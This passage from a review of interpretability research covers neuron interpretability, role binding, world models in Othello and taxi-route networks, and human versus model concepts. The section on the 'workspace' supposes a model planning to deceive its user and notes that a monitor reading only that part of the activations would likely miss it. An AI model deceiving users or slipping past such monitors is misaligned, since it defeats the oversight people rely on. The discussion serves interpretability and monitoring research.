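A concept circuit is weaker evidence of a concept than its name suggests. The extraction method looks for whatever connections a model needs to complete the statements, so it would also find a circuit in a model that had memorized them one by one. The different wording in the test rules out the crudest kind of memorization, but it does not show that a model could use an invented concept in a new situation. Yao and colleagues say their test leaves out such broader abilities.

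### Whether single neurons stand for concepts

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. Anthropic (2022) reported that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to match clean features, and Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of them. In Astral Codex Ten's example, neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 such pairs, enough for a great many concepts, but each neuron is then involved in many unrelated concepts and is hard to interpret alone.

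In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the jumble of unrelated concepts in individual neurons is mostly an illusion. Cammarata had helped to establish the older view. One of its standard examples was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks both have a V shape in common. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Other neurons seem to start responding to related patterns as they develop. One that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

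In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3 32B, Cammarata treated each neuron as having two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He did not yet understand 2% to 4%. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what is regarded as a single thing. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

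Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, in a much older model, GPT-2 XL. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the 1.7% and 90% figures are therefore not directly comparable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that when Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, he judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. Comparing 1.7% with 70% is fairer because the model is the same, although both the tools and the standard had changed.

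Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), offers better evidence than the audit. The researchers used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does. Another model, given only the description, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy version of the test, because a passage about the *Titanic* is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about another shipwreck. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which is difficult to do with a wrong description. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

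Anthropic's findings of November 2026 partly support Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely both when the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output always has the same meaning, but it would be a mistake to call the neuron a concept of the apostle, because its inputs have only a name in common.

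Other studies also give mixed results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that researchers need no more neurons than autoencoder features to describe a model's computations. But *NeuronScope* (2026) separates single neurons into several meanings, such as causation and the use of prepositions. *Signal in the Noise* reports that seemingly unrelated concepts interfere with one another inside models, but in patterns that carry over from small models to larger ones. This is evidence against both the idea that networks mix concepts at random and the idea that they hardly mix them.

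Even if most neurons have one main function, there may be too many of them to follow. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they studied in one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 models needed for a single token if its loss was to rise by the same amount. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000, or 38% of its neurons, and the largest needed about 286,000, or 22%.

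Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks that Cammarata's idea of a single meaning is too loose and that the work does not change the big picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also worries that a neuron with a harmless meaning could do something different in combination with others. His worry seems right, because Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. The older view therefore exaggerated how jumbled neurons are, but a concept like "bird" could still depend on many neurons that are each easy to describe.

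### Unused information, human labels and missing words

The main objection to probes is that they can find information the model never uses. A powerful enough probe may even learn to compute the property itself. To check for this, researchers can give each word a random label and train the same probe to predict the labels. If it predicts them nearly as well as it predicts the property, its success is weak evidence about the model. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can remove the property's direction from the activations and measure whether the model gets worse at tasks that need the property. This test can miss information the model uses, because the model may carry the same information in several places and keep working without one of them.

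Another objection is that people choose the labels. The "God" feature's label was too narrow, and the cat-and-car neuron may have needed only one label, "V shape", instead of two. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of code in web addresses and to some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" in both. But people who look hard for a common theme will often find one, whether or not the network uses it. The best protection is to test a label on new cases, especially ones that nearly fit. For the "V shape" label, these would include a round-faced cat and a pointed object that is neither an animal nor a vehicle.

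Summary scores for sparse autoencoders don't remove this problem. Autoencoders can find features that look meaningful even in untrained networks with random parameters, because patterns in the text persist through the network's calculations. To show that a feature reflects something the model has learned, researchers should therefore compare it with features from an untrained network.

A model may also have concepts for which people have no words. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the sense of righteousness people feel when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. Readers will recognize this feeling, even though English has no word for it. Other features may be harder to describe or detect. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as saying that a large part of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable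 dark matter".

This makes it risky to conclude that a model lacks a concept just because nobody has found it. A researcher looking for separate "cat" and "car" neurons would have missed the V-shape neuron, which responds to both cats and cars. Steering can help because researchers can switch off a feature without being able to describe it, then see which tasks the model gets wrong.

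## Whether models represent how things fit together

To distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", a model needs to represent which animal does the chasing, in addition to having features for cats, dogs and chasing. This is the problem of binding. Understanding a whole domain similarly requires knowing how its parts connect. A person who could recognize every street corner in Manhattan, but had no idea which streets joined them, would struggle to find a route across the city.

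### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

Anyone who can think that cats chase dogs can also think that dogs chase cats. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that this is because thoughts have parts that combine by rules, as words do in a sentence. They called this system a language of thought. The two thoughts have the same three parts in different positions, so a mind that can form one can form the other.

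A neural network that can represent "cats chase dogs" can't necessarily represent "dogs chase cats". An engineer could build one with a unit for the first and nothing for the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn treated people's ability to think both as a fact that any theory of the mind has to explain, whereas Evans's generality constraint makes a similar ability a condition for having concepts. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a network could have this ability reliably only by implementing a system of symbols, in which case the symbols would explain it. Later critics replied that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, which would make their challenge easier for networks to meet.

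In one well-known reply, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a network on a changing stream of small tasks that required it to combine known parts in new ways. They reported that it became about as systematic as people. Their result shows that a network can learn this skill when researchers train it for that purpose, but not that a language model acquires it from predicting text.

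### Why adding up concepts loses the order

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network's activations are roughly a sum of the directions for the concepts present. Suppose that a very small network represents each word by two numbers:

cats = (3, 1), chase = (0, 2), dogs = (1, 2)

The sum for "cats chase dogs" is

(3, 1) + (0, 2) + (1, 2) = (4, 5)

and the sum for "dogs chase cats" is also (4, 5), because the order of addition makes no difference. A later part of the network that receives only these two numbers can't recover who chased whom.

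The network could instead have separate features for cats as the chaser and cats as the chased. But it would need a feature for every combination of a word and a position, and a language has many of both. It would also have to learn each combination separately, so it might represent cats as the chaser but not as the chased, which is the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn raised.

In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a more economical solution, the tensor product. It gives each role (a position in the structure) its own numbers, and combines them with the numbers for the filler, the word in that position. Suppose the roles are

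subject = (1, 1), object = (1, −1)

To bind a word to a role, multiply each of the word's numbers by each of the role's numbers. This gives a two-by-two table. Adding the tables for the two nouns gives the table for the sentence:

| | Cats as subject | Dogs as object | "Cats chase dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3, 3 | 1, −1 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom row | 1, 1 | 2, −2 | 3, −1 |

For the other sentence, the nouns swap roles:

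| | Dogs as subject | Cats as object | "Dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 4, −2 |
| Bottom row | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |

The example leaves out the verb because it is the same in both sentences. Including it would require a third role and a third column.

The two sentences now have different tables, and simple arithmetic recovers the nouns. Half the sum of each row gives the subject. For "cats chase dogs" this is (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, the numbers for cats. Half the difference between the numbers in each row gives 1 and 2, the numbers for dogs. No single number in the table stands for either animal, so someone inspecting the numbers one at a time would probably miss the structure. Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that this recovery step has the same mathematical form as a linear probe.

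The numbers that represent "subject" are the same whichever word fills the role. A network that represents "cats chase dogs" this way therefore already has everything needed to represent "dogs chase cats".

### Replacing a model's representations with a formula

Language models have no built-in step that multiplies words by roles. They might still learn representations that work as if they did, and McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found good evidence that they do. Their formula for the representation of a sentence or list is

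E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where each f is a filler, each r is its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication shown in the tables. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result into a list of numbers as long as the network's own.

The researchers first choose what the fillers and roles might be. They then adjust the numbers in the formula until its results are as close as possible to the network's activations. Finally, they replace the network's activations with the formula's results and check whether the network still gives the right answers. The formula is simple enough that it could easily fail this test. On small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, it worked at least 99.98% of the time when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends of the list. It did badly when every letter had the same role.

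McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models: Gemma 3, GPT-2 XL, GPT-OSS, Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. They used the activations at the full stop, the first point at which a model has processed the whole sentence, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from them. The network could reconstruct every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", even when given the formula's version of the activations. With more complicated sentences, roles based on word position worked much better than roles based on grammar, so the activations at the full stop seem to encode mainly word order.

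A separate network did the reconstructing, so this experiment can't show whether the language models themselves use the information. To test that, the researchers studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, in more detail. It had to do arithmetic, solve syllogisms, predict the output of short programs, and rewrite sentences in three ways, such as changing the tense. The researchers replaced its activations for the whole problem, at every layer, with those given by the formula. Its accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task.

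The researchers could also edit a sentence inside the model. In one example, GPT-OSS had to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. They subtracted the formula's numbers for "polite" describing the object and added its numbers for "polite" describing the subject. The model then responded as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving an adjective this way worked 98.0% of the time, moving a relative clause 95.8%, and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%. Across 31 types of edit in all six tasks, the average success rate was 90.3%.

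Edits that followed word order but not the grammar mostly failed, so GPT-OSS was not relying on word position alone. Moving a word also worked much less well when the researchers changed only the activations at that word, because the activations at later words also contain information about the structure. These results go well beyond probing because the edits changed the model's answers as the formula predicted.

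### New combinations of word and role

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the formula could predict combinations that it had not been fitted to. For example, they fitted it to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, then used it on sentences in which it was. If a network stored "scientist as subject" as a separate item, the formula would have nothing to base its prediction on. Even a perfect guesser would then have to put the leftover words into the leftover positions at random, and would get them all right with probability

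1/n!

for n new combinations. With three, that is 1 in 6. The formula did much better than this for almost every network, although not for GPT-OSS's arithmetic.

The researchers withheld these combinations only from the formula. The language models had probably processed many sentences about scientists doing things. The test therefore shows that the representations of familiar combinations share their parts, but not that a model can handle a word in a role where it never appeared during training. Networks often do badly at that. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may give a network well-organized representations only of the combinations in its training data.

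Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly say that this meets only half of their challenge. The other half matters less in practice for a model trained on trillions of tokens than for the small networks in the hedgehog study, because the larger model will have already seen most ordinary words in each grammatical role. It matters more for newly coined product names and unusual technical terms.

McCoy and colleagues think that networks approximate symbols without quite having them. Their view falls between that of Fodor and Pylyshyn and that of researchers who would do without symbols altogether. When the separate network reconstructed complicated sentences from one of GPT-OSS's middle layers, it got 71% exactly right from the real activations and 96% from the formula's approximation of them. The formula seems to have produced a cleaner copy of a structure that is only roughly present in the model. It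 also leaves out a good deal. In Zhang and McCoy's tests on short sentences, a similar formula explained somewhat more than 60% of the variation in language models' activations. The remaining variation could be noise or something the models need for less regular language.

### A readable part of the model that leaves out the roles

Even if a model represents who did what, a particular tool for reading its activations may not show this. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues described a small part of a language model's activations that researchers can translate into words, which they called a workspace. It accounts for only 6% to 7% of the variation in the activations, but changing the concepts in it has a large effect on what the model writes. A tool that translates the workspace might reveal what a model is about to do. But a list containing "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" doesn't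 show whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans to deceive the model.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the workspace also contains the roles. They gave sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse to Qwen3.6 27B and two versions of Gemma 3, varying the word order and grammar so that position did not reveal who had acted. At the end of the sentence, a probe using the full activations identified who did what with about 98% accuracy. Its accuracy was 57% to 59% using the workspace alone, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was slightly higher, 59% to 64%, using a randomly chosen part of the activations the same size as the workspace. Using everything except the workspace, the probe was still at least 95% accurate.

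These findings are compatible with those of McCoy and colleagues, who edited the full activations. But the probe that reached 98% had trained on sentences about the same pairs. When it had trained on other pairs, its accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28%, well below chance. Tensor products may explain a fall to chance, but not below it. The difference between the two tables for cats and dogs depends on the numbers for cats and dogs as well as on the roles, so a probe that has learned that difference won't necessarily work for lions and zebras.

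The evidence that the workspace plays no part in binding is weaker. Steering along the workspace's role directions changed the models' assignment of roles no more than control edits did, but a check on the strength of the editing method failed in all three models. In Gemma 3 27B, removing the most active workspace directions at the person's name cut accuracy about roles from 99% to 74%, though the model could still identify each person. Dawlah and colleagues found no comparable damage specific to roles in the other two models. A monitor that reads only the workspace would probably miss who is planning to deceive whom, even when the rest of the model represents it.

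### What counts as a world model

A world model is an internal representation of the states of a domain and the rules by which they change. In the board game Othello, a state is the arrangement of discs, and the rules determine where a player can move and which discs flip as a result.

Researchers had used the term loosely, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed criteria that an experiment can check. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the network receives camera images, and the model might be the robot's position on a floor plan. They require the following:

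- A simple calculation, such as a linear probe, recovers the state from the activations.
- The same kind of calculation cannot recover the state directly from the input. Otherwise the network did not have to learn it.
- The state is not just a restatement of the network's output. If researchers train a network to report the robot's position, it is no surprise to find the position inside.
- The network uses the representation, so that changing it changes the output in the predicted way.

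The second condition is easy to overlook. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough geographic information, so a map of the world inside a language model may reflect less learning than it seems to. The note also allows for a local world model, which works only for some inputs, and suggests that this is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

These criteria concern only states, so a network could meet them by representing every position correctly without representing the rules that lead from one position to the next. A full world model must also represent those rules. The criteria exclude systems that, like Block's machine, never make a mistake but only look up their answers.

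### Othello

The Othello network described earlier, whose moves changed when researchers edited its internal board, comes close to meeting all of these conditions. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The first chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, they trained another network on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves, and it made illegal moves just 0.02% of the time.

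The low error rates for reading the board came from a fairly powerful probe. On an untrained network, that probe was wrong about 26% of the time, so it was not simply working out the board by itself. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was wrong more than 20% of the time, even on the trained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so a black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" at every turn. Linear probes trained to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" were highly accurate.

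In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found the same kind of representation in an Othello network with only one layer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that the larger network also represents which discs each move flips, so it represents part of the rules as well as the state of the board.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg treat the Othello board as a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour. They acknowledge that later investigations found the network also uses various brittle heuristics.

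### Two routes to the same place

Choosing legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it looks. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are hardly ever full.

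They proposed a better test. In a domain with fixed rules, what can happen next depends only on the current state, however one got there. Suppose that two taxis have taken different routes to the same corner and are heading for the same address. Any series of turns that is legal for one is legal for the other. In symbols, let q(s) be the state that a sequence of moves s leads to, and L(s) the set of continuations that a model accepts after it. Then

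if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then L(s₁) = L(s₂)

A matching test checks that a model accepts different continuations after routes that lead to different places.

They tried this on networks trained to give turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan. Their map of the real street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from the shortest routes between the start and end of taxi rides, another from routes that were shortest under varied traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. All three chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. The first also found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But on the test with two routes to the same place, the three networks scored only 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, where a perfect map would score 1.

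Vafa and colleagues then added detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random. This table gives the share of routes that remained valid all the way to the destination:

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest-route network did even worse than the 69% suggests. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of being a detour, the share of routes with at least one is about

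1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32

so only about a third of the routes had a detour at all, and nearly all of those must have failed. The network trained on random walks was far sturdier, probably because its training data had taken it to all sorts of places by all sorts of routes.

Yet even this network's directions implied a strange map of Manhattan. To draw it, the researchers had to add streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Correct directions with random errors added at the network's error rate gave a much better map. The researchers concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street plan.

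The results with the two Othello networks were similar to these. The network trained on random games passed the new tests and handled unexpected moves almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games did badly on the tests and failed as soon as a move was unexpected. Both had looked similar under earlier tests. Good players choose from a narrow range of moves, so their games may be a poor way to learn what the rules allow.

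### Planets without gravity

A model can also predict a domain well without having learned its underlying law. Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes by a force between two bodies,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses do not cover.

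Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, and they used a program to find a formula that fitted them. The formula did not resemble Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

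The comparison with Newton is a somewhat harsh test of the network. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so a network hardly needs to represent mass to predict positions. This doesn't explain why the network's formula kept changing, however, and a scientist who hoped to discover a law by training such a network would have been misled.

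In the same study, the researchers tested Othello networks by giving each possible board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and training the networks on a few examples. A network that represented the game in terms of boards should give the same label to any two games that reach the same board, and often different labels to different boards. Instead, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

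### How a good map can produce bad directions

The Othello probes suggest that networks can represent a domain accurately, while the taxi directions suggest that a network's map can be badly flawed. Both could be right if a network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position on the map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the taxi network trained on random walks and found that this is largely what happens.

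They could read the current intersection from the network with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. To test whether the network uses this information, they changed its internal representation of its position to another intersection one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then chose the right turn for the new position. It never chose that turn without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they edited in a random intersection instead.

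The network represents the streets as well. The researchers set its position to a particular intersection and gave it a turn. For 76.6% of streets, the representation of the correct next intersection grew most, and for 93.3% it was among the top five. The network also has a kind of compass that represents the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

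The trouble arises because most of the variation among 4,516 intersections lies in only 244 dimensions, which makes their directions overlap. The signal for the taxi's true position is usually stronger than the others. It weakens when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training but was much more common in the earlier tests. The signal for another intersection can then become the strongest, and the network may choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible at the taxi's true position. Beckmann and colleagues attributed about 94% of the illegal turns in the map-drawing test to weak position signals, interference from other intersections, or both.

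Many of these slips do no harm, because intersections that allow the same turns have similar representations. If the network confuses two corners where a driver can go north or east, its next turn will still be legal, and its record of recent positions often helps it recover. This also suggests another way to read the Othello result about legal moves, since a network may group positions by the moves they allow and still represent each position separately.

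The test with two routes to the same place also measures whether a network can keep track of its location on long, unusual journeys. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the network had correctly placed both taxis at the same intersection. Yet 94 of the pairs failed the test because the combined journeys were so long and unusual that the network later lost its place. The test is still a good measure of how consistently a network behaves, but a low score doesn't prove that its map is wrong.

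When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The score for two routes to the same place rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so losing track of its position may not be the network's only problem. The method also requires someone to supply the correct position after every turn.

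Only the network trained on random walks has the good map. In the two networks trained on shortest routes, the same method reliably recovered the positions of only 13% and 17% of intersections, and it found fewer than a quarter of the street connections. The original conclusion still looks right for those networks. Network size mattered less than the variety of training routes. A smaller network trained on random walks made fewer illegal turns than the large one.

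### How much of this applies to language models

The Othello, taxi and orbit networks each learned one task from one kind of sequence. They aren't all tiny (the largest taxi network has 1.5 billion parameters), but their worlds are all much tidier than the one ordinary text describes, as noted earlier for Othello. These experiments show what next-token training can produce, but not how often it does so in a model trained on all kinds of text.

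The evidence from language models themselves is more limited. McCoy and colleagues made their detailed edits in one model, using short problems with a regular form. In 2021 Belinda Li and colleagues found that language models could track, imperfectly, the state of a small imaginary world from English descriptions of actions in it. Beckmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which language models formed a useful representation of something in the prompt but sometimes failed to use it.

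In a 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models puzzles about three people sitting in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored only 0.21 on the test of whether a model allows the same continuations in both cases. GPT-4 may have had no stable representation of the seats, or it may have had one and lost track of it, as the taxi network did. OpenAI has not released the model's parameters, so outside researchers can't examine them to find out.

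## Human and model concepts compared, and training on concepts directly

A network can keep track of an Othello board without having anything like a person's concept of a lemon. Researchers compare human and model concepts by looking at relations between concepts, such as whether people and models both treat a lemon as more like a strawberry than like a tennis ball. They can't compare the concepts directly, because a person's concept is in a brain and a model's is a list of numbers.

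### The odd one out

In the odd-one-out task, people look at three things and pick the one that belongs least. Researchers can get a model's choice from its activations by measuring how similar each pair is. A common measure is the cosine,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The item outside the most similar pair is the odd one out.

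Suppose a model represents things by how edible and how round they are:

lemon = (3, 2), strawberry = (3, 1), tennis ball = (0, 3)

Now add a third number for how yellow each one is: 4 for the lemon, 0 for the strawberry and 4 for the tennis ball. The similarities are:

| Pair | Without colour | With colour |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon and strawberry | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Lemon and tennis ball | 0.55 | 0.82 |
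| Strawberry and tennis ball | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Removing colour changes the odd one out from the strawberry to the tennis ball. Both choices are reasonable, and people often disagree about triplets like this one, so no method could predict every person's choice.

The largest set of human answers comes from THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. More than 12,000 people made a total of 4.7 million choices among these objects.

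### Concepts drawn from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used a reverse dictionary to get concepts out of Llama 3 70B, a model trained only on text. The prompt contained example descriptions, each followed by an arrow and the right word, then a new description with the word missing. The model supplied the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

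The researchers also checked whether the model was merely copying matches from the prompt. They put the description they were testing in the prompt, paired with a wrong answer such as a random letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong answer. As the researchers added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word.

They then took the activations at the arrow, where the model is about to name the thing, and used them to predict people's odd-one-out choices. These predictions were right 52.4% of the time. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time, and the researchers estimated that disagreement between people limits accuracy to 67.7%. The model's score was a little over halfway from guessing to that limit. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, was right 43.5% of the time.

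The model did worst where people relied on colour or texture. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the people saw photographs and the model had only descriptions. The blind speaker discussed earlier would be at a similar disadvantage. Xu and colleagues point out that people blind from birth also differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about colour.

The activations did better on broader questions. Using them to sort 962 objects into 23 categories, such as animals or food, gave the right category for 90.6% of the objects. Comparing each object with the average of a category worked about as well as comparing it with single members, so this result doesn't favour either prototype or exemplar theory. The activations also predicted how people rate animals for speed or size, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 such scales.

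These results are good evidence that a model can learn much of the structure of human concepts from text. But the prompt was designed to bring that structure out, and Xu and colleagues accept that models may not use it when they write ordinary text.

Researchers can also test which things a model treats as similar by asking it directly. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked each of 77 open models 35,000 questions, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car. They used the answers to build a map of 128 objects for each model, then compared it with a map built from people's choices. Models further trained to follow instructions matched people best. Training on images as well as text did not help, which is surprising given the trouble with colour, but the study included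 few such models.

Some of the open models matched people better than the far more capable GPT-5.4, so a model can be much more capable than another without having more human-like ideas of what resembles what. Even FastText did notably well. It probably looks better here than in Xu and colleagues' study because a map can be roughly right if it separates animals from furniture, while predicting individual choices requires finer distinctions.

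### Do models compress too much?

A category saves effort by leaving out detail. Someone who knows only that an animal is a bird can guess that it has feathers, but can't tell whether it is a robin or a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, argue that people and models balance effort and detail differently. They compared more than 40 models with people's ratings, from three classic 1970s studies, of how well 1,049 items fitted 34 categories.

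The researchers score a set of categories by

L = I(X; C) + βD

where a lower score is better. I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's category gives about which item it is. For example, it takes 3 bits to pick out one of eight animals. If the animals are in two groups of four, it takes 2 bits to pick one out of its group, so the category gives 1 bit. D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category in the model's activations, so it measures how much detail the category loses. With eight categories of one animal each, the first part is 3 and D is zero. With a single category, the first part is zero and D is as large as it can be. The researchers set β, the weight on lost detail, to 1.

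They first used k-means, a standard clustering method, to group the items by each model's activations. Every model's groups matched the human categories better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 model with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60.

Most models reflected people's judgments of typicality only weakly. People consider robins more typical birds than penguins, so if a model captured this, one might expect its numbers for "robin" to be closer to its numbers for "bird" than those for "penguin" are. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2. The models' groups also had lower L scores than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively and lose meaning as a result, while people keep "inefficient"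 concepts because those concepts are more flexible.

The L scores are poor evidence for this conclusion. Human categories have no activations of their own, so their distances have to be computed from the model's activations. K-means tries to minimize these same distances for a given number of groups. Nearly any categories people formed for other reasons would therefore score worse, whether they were rich in meaning or just badly chosen. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between L scores and performance on a general knowledge test, though they compared only 13 models.

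The weak match on typicality depends partly on which numbers the researchers used. Many of their figures come from a model's input layer, which holds a fixed list of numbers for each token before any computation. When a model split a word into two tokens, the researchers averaged their numbers. They also tried later layers, with each item in a sentence such as "This is a robin", and the match was still weak. But a model doesn't need to work out how typical a robin is to continue that sentence. Word2Vec, a method from 2013, had correlations of 0.35 to 0.44, far above those of Llama 3.1 70B. Word2Vec can't answer a question, so a higher correlation doesn't seem to show a better understanding of concepts.

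The figures for agreement on categories also need checking. Shani and colleagues give an average of about 0.45 for the input layer, but every value in their table of results for individual models is below 0.3.

The results of Shani and colleagues conflict with those of Xu and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Xu and colleagues took activations when the model had to name an object, and gave their program the members of each category before it classified a new object. Shani and colleagues' program had to find the categories unaided, which is harder. Both studies found that models separate birds from furniture much as people do, but match people less well on finer judgments.

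### Learning a concept from a few examples

People can also form a new concept from very few examples. In the number game, which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in the 1990s, players see some numbers between 1 and 100 that fit a hidden concept and judge whether other numbers fit it. According to *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), people who know only that 16 fits think 64 is about 50% likely to fit. When they know that 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit, they are almost certain that other powers of two fit, unsure about 24, and nearly certain that 23 does not fit.

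A simple calculation explains the change. Suppose the examples are drawn at random from the concept. The probability of a concept *h* after *n* examples that fit it is then proportional to

P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

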